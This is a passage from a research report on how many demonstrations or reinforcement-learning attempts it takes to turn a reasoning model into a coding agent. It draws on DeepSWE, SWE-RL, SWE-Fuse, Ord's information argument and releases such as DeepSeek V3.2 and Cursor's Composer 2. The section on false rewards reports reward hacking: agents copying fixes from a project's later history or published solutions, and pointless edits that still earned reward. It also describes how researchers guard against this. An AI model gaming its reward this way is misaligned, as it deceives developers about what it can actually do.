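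The count also leaves out failed attempts and human choices. SWE-smith needed about three and a half runs for every trajectory it kept. Xiao and colleagues don't count attempts in this way, but four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each of the 78 queries, repeating the work until it succeeded. For the 18 queries that came from GitHub, the team sampled 100 pull requests from each of 100 popular projects, had GPT-5 write queries from them, checked several thousand for quality and chose the 18 that best suited their purpose. Ma and colleagues' method needs fewer examples partly because a human programmer has already fixed every bug in them.

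Such labour is not always necessary. One author set up the 128 code projects behind SWE-smith in about 20 hours, and programs generated the bugs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fully automated way to produce long command-line trajectories. If automated filters keep improving, outsiders will be able to curate data as LIMI did without four doctoral students, though they will still need a large pool of raw runs to filter.

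Finally, trajectories vary in length. LIMI's 78 trajectories total about 3.3 million tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Those of Ahmad and colleagues average about 33,000 tokens of the model's own writing, not counting tool output. Raoof and colleagues cut each example off at about 33,000 tokens in total during their pipeline experiments. Training also repeats examples. The CodeArts team made four passes over its 752 examples, and Raoof and colleagues made seven over their sets of 10,000. In tokens, LIMI used roughly 40% as much data as the 100 trajectories that were enough for Kimi-Dev, so the two results are much closer than the claims around them suggest.

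### Starting from a model that has never acted

Nobody has published a clean test of withholding. Such a test would start with a strong reasoning model whose developer kept agentic data out of every stage of training. Researchers would then fine-tune it on nested subsets of demonstrations from a single source and score it on tasks it couldn't have seen.

The oldest studies, FireAct and AgentTuning, almost certainly started with models that had not been trained on agent logs, because they used Llama 2, which was developed before such logs were common. But Llama 2 was a weak reasoner, and the tasks were simple by present standards. The starting models in LIMI and the CodeArts experiments were already agents before the experiments began. Raoof and colleagues used a single family of starting models and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its earlier training from the effect of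 their data.

Among the supervised studies with a known number of examples, SWE-smith comes closest to testing a model without agentic training. The Qwen2.5 family had no deliberate agentic training, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored only 6.8% in a standard harness. It needed at most 500 trajectories to reach 28%, and between 500 and about 5,000 to reach 40%. daVinci-Env started from Qwen2.5-32B with only its pretraining and reached 62.4%. An outsider can therefore build a good software agent from a model without earlier agentic training, but needs thousands of trajectories or more instead of hundreds.

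Neither of these starting models was a strong reasoner. Kimi-Dev's final version was, and it needed far fewer examples, though this may be partly because its mid-training included simulated trajectories. For short software tasks, a strong reasoner that knows code well but has had no agentic training probably falls between those models and Kimi-Dev, with an $N$ of a few hundred to a few thousand trajectories for a resolve rate of around 40%. This estimate assumes a competent teacher, and it would be much less reliable for a reasoner that knows mathematics well and code poorly.

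## What a short run of reinforcement learning adds

Most estimates of $N$ for supervised fine-tuning assume that the outsider has a strong agent to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, so an outsider could use it even if every developer withheld agentic training, as long as the starting model sometimes succeeds. The model's progress also doesn't depend on a teacher's quality, because tests determine what counts as success.

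Producing the tasks doesn't take a strong agent either. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, the collection that Golubev and colleagues trained on, was built from about 450,000 pull requests in 30,000 projects. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. A program then ran the project's tests before and after the human fix, and kept the task only if the fix made every failing test pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks.

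### One training step

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company and a research team called Agentica trained with reinforcement learning and no demonstrations. At each training step, the system drew 64 tasks and started eight attempts at each, for a total of 512. Each attempt ran in its own isolated copy of a project, where the model read files, edited them and ran commands until it submitted a fix or hit a limit. The system then ran a selection of the project's tests and gave the attempt a reward of 1 if they all passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

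Together AI then weights each attempt much as Golubev and colleagues did, but subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts at the task instead of the average of the whole group. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success is compared with seven attempts that include one success, so its weight is $1 - 1/7$, or about $+0.86$. Each failure is compared with seven attempts that include two successes, so its weight is $0 - 2/7$, or about $-0.29$. Together AI doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because doing so would give extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

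A cap stops any single update from going too far. In the first stage of their reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues set the cap so that training stopped pushing up the probability of a token in a successful run once it had risen by 30%. A token with a probability of 0.5 could rise to about 0.65 before the next round of attempts.

### Six days on 64 GPUs

Together AI started from Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It took about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym and removed any that came from the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, which is about 102,000 attempts in total, or 23 per task. This took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% with one attempt per task, averaged over 16 runs of the benchmark. The widely quoted figure of 59%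 comes from making 16 attempts at each task and using other models to pick the best.

The trained model had learned to find and run the project's existing tests to check that its fix hadn't broken anything else, and to write scripts that tried unusual inputs. It also learned to adjust how much it reasoned, using about 2,000 tokens to find the cause of a bug and only 100 to 200 for a step such as searching a file. During training, its responses got shorter and its runs got longer.

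Together AI presents DeepSWE's result as better than those of several models that other groups had fine-tuned on demonstrations from stronger agents, but the models had different starting points. The SWE-smith group took Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.8% to 40.2%, a gain of 33 points, with 5,016 demonstrations. DeepSWE gained 19 points from about 20 times as many attempts. Its starting model, Qwen3, was already a better agent and probably had some agentic training, so DeepSWE isn't a clean test of withholding that training either.

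Long reasoning seems to have mattered. When Together AI ran the same kind of training with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode switched off, the model improved little. The team suspected that the model may be too small to do the work without reasoning at length.

### Building on the model's own successes

Golubev and colleagues, at the cloud company Nebius, started from a larger model that was not trained to reason at length, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They report scores after each stage, both on SWE-bench Verified and on newer tasks from SWE-rebench that they had kept out of training:

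| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, any of ten attempts | New tasks from May, one attempt | New tasks from June, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second stage of reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

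The team first ran the starting model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks. About 9% of the attempts passed the tests, giving 6,548 successful runs. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these runs nearly doubled the score. The team mainly wanted to fix badly formatted commands at this stage, and much of the gain probably came from that.

In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the agent could take at most 40 turns. Its reward shrank with every turn from the tenth onwards, by up to a full point at the limit, so a fix submitted after 25 turns earned 0.5 instead of 1. This stage added 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. Gains on the newer tasks were of a similar size, so contamination can't explain most of the improvement.

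For the second stage, the team doubled the turn limit to 80 and the context to 131,000 tokens. They dropped tasks the agent had never solved and those it already solved about two-thirds of the time, leaving 2,028. The agent took more steps and submitted its work more often. It gained another three points on SWE-bench Verified, but its two scores on newer tasks hardly changed. One fell by 1.5 points and the other rose by half a point, both within the margin of error. The more expensive stage seems to have added little that carried over to unfamiliar code.

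Scores over ten tries help to separate reliability from new ability. Before any training, the model solved 31% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. After training, it solved 39% in a single try, so part of what it learned was to do consistently what it could already do occasionally. But its ten-try score also rose, to 58.4%, so it was solving many tasks that it had failed in all ten tries before training.

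### Learning from repairs without an environment

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's software repair even if the model never acts in an environment. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on bug reports paired with the relevant source files. The model reasoned at length and wrote a fix in a single response. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of the fix matched the human programmer's, or $-1$ if the format was wrong. Nobody had to install a project or run a test, so the method works on almost any public repository with a record of past fixes. Each of the 1,600 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 819,000 attempts, each much shorter than an agent run.

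The finished model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a fixed workflow that wrote 500 candidate fixes per task and used generated tests to choose one. With 20 candidates it reached 33.6%. These figures aren't comparable with the single-attempt results of DeepSWE or the Nebius agent.

Another of their experiments gave the model the correct files and asked for a single fix. The original Llama model resolved 5.4% of tasks and the trained model 34.8%. But the original model wrote its answer in the required format only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% after training. Among correctly formatted answers, its success rate was about 44%, higher than the trained model's 36%. That comparison is biased, because the original model may have got the format right mainly on easy tasks. But when the researchers drew 20 samples per task and kept only the well-formatted ones, the original model still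 succeeded on about 37% of the tasks with a usable answer. On this test, training seems mostly to have helped the model put fixes it could already produce into the required format.

The training also improved skills other than bug fixing. Scores on a test of predicting a program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. Scores on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, although most of that gain disappears when the grader accepts answers in more than one format. A version fine-tuned on worked examples did worse than the original Llama model on several of these tests.

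Like Kimi-Dev's reinforcement learning on one-shot repairs, this training doesn't count as agentic, so a developer that withheld agentic training could still use it, which would probably shorten the remaining step to an agent. Wei and colleagues didn't take that step, but they planned to add interaction later. They list as a limitation that their model cannot learn from the results of its actions.

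### When no attempt succeeds

The update depends on differences between attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight attempts per group and a 10% success rate, 57% of groups are useful. At a 0.2% success rate, fewer than 2% are, and the system uses almost all its computing on attempts it learns nothing from. Larger groups are useful more often. At a 2% success rate, increasing the group size from eight to 64 raises the share of useful groups from about 15% to about 73%.

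The average success rate is misleading because some tasks are far harder than others. With an 11.4% chance of solving each task in SWE-bench Verified, the Nebius starting model would have solved about 70% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 31%, so ten attempts would have given reinforcement learning no signal on the other 69%.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that sell them environments, for the research group Epoch AI. Several said they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3% on each task, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A good collection contains tasks at many levels of difficulty, so that the model learns on the easier ones until it can solve some that were impossible at first. This probably explains why DeepSWE's tasks worked and others didn't. Together AI tried the same method on tasks from SWE-smith and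 SWE-Gym, and often every attempt at a task failed.

Partial credit is another way to provide a training signal. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of their model that got a reward of 1 only for reproducing the human fix exactly. Its average reward was still about zero after 1,600 steps. It learned the format, because badly formatted answers lost a point, but it resolved 29.0% of tasks when given the correct files, almost six percentage points less than the version trained with partial credit.

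### Instability and false rewards

Training can also make an agent worse. Together AI found that an agent sometimes fixed the bug in its first ten steps and then changed unrelated files. If the tests still passed, the reward reinforced the pointless edits too, and eventually performance collapsed. To prevent this, the team ignored any run that hit a limit on time, length or number of steps, so that only runs the agent ended by submitting its work counted.

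Golubev and colleagues warn against ignoring overlong runs. In their experience, the agent was often stuck in a loop during these runs. Ignoring them meant that the agent was never penalised for looping, so it could loop more often. They penalise long runs instead, which avoids this problem. The disagreement may arise because different kinds of overlong run were more common in each project.

The team also had a subtler problem. Partway through training, they upgraded the software that generates the model's text, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default. Scores improved at first, then fell within five to ten rounds. The training update depends on the probability each token had when it was sampled. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the filter removes some of its competitors, the real chance of sampling it might rise to 0.75. The update still uses 0.6, so every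 step is slightly wrong. Performance recovered once the team turned the filter off. Problems like this make it harder for a newcomer to repeat a published result, even with the code and data.

The reward may also fail to measure what the designers want. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this problem, known as reward hacking, as their top concern. For example, a model might search for a published solution, or look through a project's later history and copy the fix. In *SWE-Fuse*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted every record dated after the bug report from their test environments and discarded training runs in which the agent had used commands that display the project's history.

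The opposite error also occurs, when an environment fails to reward correct work. Wen and colleagues found an R2E-Gym task whose bug report is about how warnings are handled, but whose tests check a fix to how TIFF images are saved. An agent that correctly repaired the reported bug would get no reward. DeepSWE's tasks also came from R2E-Gym, so an agent can evidently improve even when some tasks are faulty, although it may waste many attempts on them.

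### Demonstrations before trial and error

A small set of demonstrations can move a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often enough to learn from reinforcement learning. In the Nebius project, a single demonstration in the prompt helped the starting model produce its first successful runs, and fine-tuning on those runs raised its success rate before reinforcement learning began. Demonstrations can also break a habit that trial and error would strengthen, such as avoiding tools, which Yu and colleagues observed in a small reasoning model.

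Wen and colleagues recorded 14,350 runs by Google's Gemini 3, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on them, and then trained the models with reinforcement learning. Without this fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model needed more than 200 steps of reinforcement learning. With it, models improved quickly and ended with higher rewards. This evidence comes from training curves, and the researchers don't report benchmark scores for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

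Other projects supply a rough comparison, since several groups started from Qwen3-32B:

| Training | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DeepSWE) | 42.2% |
| 100,000 demonstrations (Raoof and colleagues) | 54.0% |
| 14,350 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning (SWE-Fuse) | 60.2% |

The gap between 42% and 60% is a fair indication of how much an outsider would lose without a strong agent to copy, although the harnesses differ and the 2026 projects had better teachers than anyone had in mid-2025.

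Most of the improvement in *SWE-Fuse* probably came from the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of demonstration runs and tested it on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. It resolved 13.5% with no fine-tuning, 24.5% with 1,000 runs, 35.0% with 8,000, and 39.0% with all of them. After reinforcement learning, it resolved 43.0% of the full benchmark. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added only about four points, though the two test sets differ.

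Starting with demonstrations doesn't always help. Together AI fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, then applied reinforcement learning. None had improved after 100 rounds. These models were already nearly as good as the SWE-smith model, so demonstrations and reinforcement learning may both have been approaching the limit of what a model could learn from those tasks. Wen and colleagues got much better results, but they used different tasks, a better teacher and a different training algorithm, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

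### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per unit of computation. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the actual one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token can reveal at most about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is lowers that to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that using the preceding text lowers it to about 3. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that it trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That also comes to about 3 bits per token.

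A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord expects this gap to widen as tasks get longer. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens per attempt. On tasks like these, reinforcement learning would give about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

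One bit is the maximum, and the model gets it only when it succeeds half the time. For a success probability $p$, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries at most 0.47 bits of information per attempt at a success rate of 10%, 0.14 bits at 2%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. It therefore takes many attempts to learn to do something at all, and many to learn to do it almost every time.

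By this measure, DeepSWE's 102,000 attempts supplied at most 102,000 bits, or about 13 kilobytes. If a demonstration contains 10,000 tokens of the teacher's own writing and each token gives the student only a tenth of a bit, the demonstration supplies 1,000 bits, the most that 1,000 attempts could supply. This helps explain why a few thousand demonstrations can have as much effect as 100,000 attempts.

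It's surprising that 13 kilobytes could almost double a model's resolve rate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's continued success as a long-standing puzzle for someone who had accepted Ord's reasoning. The most plausible explanation is that training used the information to select among things the model could already do. Teaching a model to run the tests before submitting takes very little information if it already knows how to run tests, while teaching it an unfamiliar programming language would take far more. If this explanation is right, a short run works well on a strong reasoner because pretraining and reasoning training have already supplied the skills. Kimi-Dev pointed to the same conclusion.

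Ord lists reasons why the argument may be weaker than it seems. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in pretraining than they allow. A graded reward could supply more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits also matter more than others, and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website.

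The argument also doesn't show that progress slows as training continues. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more computing at every stage, the shape of the curve wouldn't change. Ord's case for poor returns needs separate evidence, which *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* takes from OpenAI's published charts. The paper concludes that about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning is needed to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers.

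Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on slopes that Ord read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. On mathematics problems, using 100 times more computing power to answer raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Better algorithms can change such a slope greatly. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that training helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well, which makes each difficult task expensive to run.

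For an outsider, the length of the tasks probably matters more than this dispute. A typical attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task produces about 20,000 tokens, according to *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). At that length, as many attempts as DeepSWE used would take about two billion tokens. At Ord's figure of a million tokens per attempt, they would take about 100 billion and yield no more information.

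### Why AI companies keep buying environments

AI companies' spending on environments seems strangely high if 4,500 free tasks and six days are enough to train a useful agent. Barber and Denain cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The people they interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, at least 100 times as many as DeepSWE used. Kourabi and Patel estimate that OpenAI has bought replicas of hundreds of websites at about $20,000 each, and count more than 35 companies that sell environments.

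One reason is that environments are cheap compared with the computing used for training. Erdil and colleagues run a company, Mechanize, that sells training tasks, so they have an interest in the answer, but their arithmetic is easy to check. They assume attempts of 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens. Computing then costs $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A developer that saves money by buying a faulty task for $100 would therefore waste far more on computing than it saved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

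Developers probably buy so many environments mainly to train a wide range of skills. DeepSWE learned to fix Python bugs, while Anthropic and OpenAI want agents that can also file expense reports, update customer records and build spreadsheets. Ord expects skills from reinforcement learning to stay close to the tasks that developers train on. He points to early game-playing systems, which became superhuman at one game and learned nothing useful about others. An environment seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer well to other abilities. The *SWE-RL* results show that some transfer occurs, at least from fixing bugs to reasoning about code. If Ord is mostly right, an outsider who restored agentic training with a public set of coding tasks would get a coding agent, and would need other environments for other kinds of work.

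Training an agent to be reliable also uses up tasks. An agent that fixes 42% of bugs is useful to someone who checks its work, but a company selling an agent needs it to succeed almost every time. One interviewee suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A developer that keeps improving its model therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, and it will often have to pay for them because public tasks tend to be easier.

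Demand is also growing for longer tasks that involve several programs, such as turning a colleague's message into a finished software change. These are harder to build and grade, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000 each. An outsider can't get them just by collecting old pull requests from GitHub. Ord's figures also imply that the cost of training on these tasks rises with their length.

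Besides using environments for reinforcement learning, developers record successful runs in them and use the recordings for supervised fine-tuning. Some companies that lag behind prefer this because it is simpler than running reinforcement learning at scale. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI combines data from its various projects and feeds it back into mid-training. A developer that shares data between models this way could skip reinforcement learning for a new model and still give it a good deal of agentic training.

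## Open-weight reasoners that were later trained as agents

Since early 2025, several companies have released a strong reasoning model and, some months later, a related model that they or someone else had trained to act as an agent. These pairs are the closest thing to a full-scale trial of what happens when a large model is released with little agentic training and others add it later, though nobody planned them as experiments. The release dates show how soon a capable agent followed. Where someone ran both models in the same harness, the scores show how much performance changed. The record is biased towards success, because companies rarely release failed attempts.

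### From R1 to V3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, at the end of May. On 21 August 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.1, calling it the company's "first step toward the agent era". V3.1 can reason at length or answer directly, and DeepSeek attributed the model's better use of tools to post-training, the stages after pretraining.

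DeepSeek tested every model in the series itself. CometAPI, which sells access to models, reproduces the scores up to V3.1 and warns that DeepSeek got them in its internal harness. The scores for V3.1-Terminus, a revised version, come from its model card, and those in the last row come from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same kind of test to bugs in other programming languages.

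| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (March version) | March 2025 | 45.4% | 29.3% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 44.6% | 30.5% |
| V3.1, answering directly | August 2025 | 66.0% | 54.5% |
| V3.1-Terminus | September 2025 | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| V3.2, reasoning | December 2025 | 73.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek had trained R1-0528 to reason at length, but as an agent it fixed no more bugs than the March version of V3, which answers directly. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, R1-0528 scored 5.7% and V3 scored 13.3%. Yu and colleagues similarly found that a habit of long reasoning interfered with tool use in their small models.

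Still, 44.6% is a high score for a model that DeepSeek had not yet tried to make into an agent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is far smaller, needed 5,016 demonstrations to reach 40.2%. For a target of 40%, R1-0528 may have had an $N$ of zero. But DeepSeek had probably given it some practice at calling tools, and it may have seen some of the fixes in pretraining, so its score doesn't prove that reasoning alone is enough.

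V3.1 came out twelve weeks after R1-0528 and scored 21 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 31.3% on Terminal-Bench. Both scores are for V3.1 answering directly, so better long reasoning doesn't explain the gain.

But DeepSeek built V3.1 from V3, not by adding agentic training to R1. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek’s first hybrid model V3.1 surpasses its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks*, DeepSeek first trained V3 on another 840 billion tokens, partly to improve its handling of long inputs. That is about 2,000 times as many tokens as the largest set of trajectories in the Kimi-Dev experiments. An agent's history is one long input, so the extra pretraining could account for a good part of the improvement.

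### Post-training on 85,000 tasks

The step from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2 is easier to interpret. V3.2 processes long inputs with a method that takes less compute. To adapt the model to this method, DeepSeek trained it on about 946 billion tokens, with the same mix of data it had used to extend the earlier model's context. It then released a trial version, V3.2-Exp, which performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus. The extra tokens evidently did not improve the model much, so most of the improvement in the final V3.2 must have come from post-training.

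That improvement was nearly 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Not all of it came from agentic training, because DeepSeek also trained the model on reasoning problems in the same stage. V3.2 was rated 2386 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 2046 for V3.1-Terminus.

DeepSeek's training was much larger than the fine-tuning runs in academic studies. The company spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. It first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six fields, three of them agentic (coding, search and general tool use). The final model trained on examples the specialists produced, then went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning.

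The agentic tasks numbered about 85,000:

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Searching the web to answer a question | 50,275 |
| Repairing software | 24,667 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 |
| General tool use | 4,417 |

DeepSeek made most of these with its own models. For software repair, an agent running on V3.2 installed each project and checked the human fix, much as SWE-rebench had done. For search, one agent looked into obscure subjects and wrote questions about them, and several others tried to answer. DeepSeek kept a question only if its reference answer proved correct and every attempted answer was wrong.

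The general tasks took place in 1,827 synthetic environments. An agent filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and set a simple problem along with a program to check solutions. It then made the problem harder in steps. One example is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a meal budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. DeepSeek dropped every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts.

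DeepSeek also had to combine reasoning with tool use. It had examples of long reasoning without tools and of tool use without long reasoning, but none of the two together. So it wrote instructions telling the model to run code up to 20 times while it thought. The model followed them well only some of the time, but this was enough for reinforcement learning to build on, and training made the skill dependable.

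One of DeepSeek's experiments isolates the effect of agentic training better than any comparison between releases. The team took V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning only on the synthetic general tasks, with long reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use that were not part of the training. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and coding, scored no higher on those tests than V3.2 had before reinforcement learning, so that training did not carry over to them, as Ord would expect.

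V3.2's two modes also show that long reasoning helps a trained agent more on some tasks than others. It added only one point on SWE-bench Verified (73.1% against 72.1%), but 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and more than 11 on MCP-Mark, a test of working with outside software services. A strong reasoner's advantage may therefore be larger on tasks like the last two than the many experiments on short Python bugs suggest.

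### A reasoner without tools

On the same day as V3.2, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning data. Speciale earned gold-medal scores in the 2025 olympiads in mathematics and informatics. DeepSeek offered it through a temporary service that did not allow tool calls and closed on 15 December (DeepSeek, 2025). The model card describes Speciale as meant exclusively for deep reasoning, without support for tool calling, and gives directions for running both models locally (DeepSeek, 2025).

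Speciale is the closest any of these companies came to releasing a strong reasoner without agentic training. DeepSeek wanted to find out how far longer reasoning could go, not to limit autonomy, so it relaxed the penalty for long answers. Speciale also shares V3.2's architecture and presumably its pretraining, so any agentic data in that pretraining would have reached both models.

Leaving out the agentic data did not hurt reasoning, so a developer who withheld agentic training could still sell a model that is excellent at mathematics. Speciale beat V3.2 on all eight reasoning tests that DeepSeek reported for both, scoring 96.0% against 93.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, for example. It also wrote longer answers, averaging 23,000 tokens on those problems compared with 16,000 for V3.2, which probably explains most of its lead.

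DeepSeek tested Speciale only on reasoning, so the results don't show how well it works as an agent before further training. Fine-tuning it on nested sets of trajectories, as the Kimi-Dev group did with four versions of its model, would come close to the missing test of withholding agentic training. It would also show how weak withholding is when the developer releases an agent alongside the reasoner, since anyone who wanted an agent could train Speciale with V3.2 as the teacher, or just use V3.2.

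### Prime Intellect and INTELLECT-3

V3.1 and V3.2 came from the company that had made the original model, but Prime Intellect, an American company that builds open training software, started from another company's weights. It used GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the pretrained version of Zhipu's smaller GLM-4.5 model, which Zhipu had not yet trained to converse, reason or act. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time.

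*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first used about six million examples totalling 217 billion tokens, most of them long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. The second added about 165,000 examples, or 3.3 billion tokens, from software repair, tool use and a mixture of other environments. These 3.3 billion tokens and the 3.8 billion tokens of tool use in the first round make up about 3% of the data, but they are still about 18 times as many tokens as the full set of trajectories that Kimi-Dev used.

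Reinforcement learning followed. Each step covered 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and took about 25 minutes on 480 GPUs. Most of the training problems were in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and the model answered them without acting in an environment. The rest included software repairs, in which the agent could take up to 200 turns, and 2,200 questions that required web searches.

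The whole project, including trial runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. That comes to at most 740,000 GPU-hours, about 80 times as many as Together AI used for DeepSWE. The project covered far more than the step from reasoner to agent, because the starting model had no post-training.

INTELLECT-3 beat Zhipu's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests in the team's comparison. Scores were still rising when training stopped, and Senghaas and colleagues planned to continue with more agentic environments. The results are good evidence that an outside company can carry out a full post-training programme on open weights, but they are weak evidence about how good an agent the model is, because all six tests measure reasoning.

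A much smaller run by the same team gives more direct evidence about sample efficiency. To check their search environment, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 884 recorded examples, then gave it 122 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts each, about 62,000 in total. The model's average reward rose over the run. Qwen had already trained this model to follow instructions, and the questions resembled the ones it practised on, so the result is little evidence about more general research.

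### Cursor and Composer

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, started from a much stronger model. In March 2026 it launched a coding agent called Composer 2. Users soon found that it came from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters released in January by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reprinted Moonshot's statement confirming the link. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), one of Cursor's founders admitted that it should have named the base model from the start. Outsiders may not always learn which open model a commercial agent came from, so any list of such cases is probably incomplete.

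The added training was anything but light. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base, which implies that Cursor spent about three times as much as Moonshot had. It first continued pretraining on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a copy of its own product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the result with Kimi K2.5:

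| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | not reported | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

Cursor's training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 8.6 points, but only to the level Kimi K2.5 had already reached in Moonshot's harness. Much of that gain probably came from learning to work in Cursor's harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, because Composer 2 also scored 11 points above Moonshot's figure.

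CursorBench showed the largest gain, but it is the hardest to interpret because Cursor built it from its own engineers' sessions, and Cursor's training tasks imitate the same kind of work. Its tasks are more demanding than those in SWE-bench. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though two of them succeeded. The agent has to work out that a build tool translated one line incorrectly, which let an old error carry over into later attempts. The logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead it.

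Kimi K2.5 was already an agent, so Composer doesn't show how a reasoner becomes one. But Cursor ran a smaller experiment that helps explain what determines $N$. It continued Qwen3-Coder-30B's pretraining on code by three different amounts, then gave each version the same small set of fine-tuning examples and the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. Kimi-Dev's mid-training had a similar effect on supervised fine-tuning.

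Cursor also tracked the average score and the best score from several attempts during reinforcement learning. Both rose throughout, as they had for the Nebius agent, so the model was not merely becoming more consistent. This suggests that agentic training, at least when it is this extensive, does more than bring out a skill the model already has.

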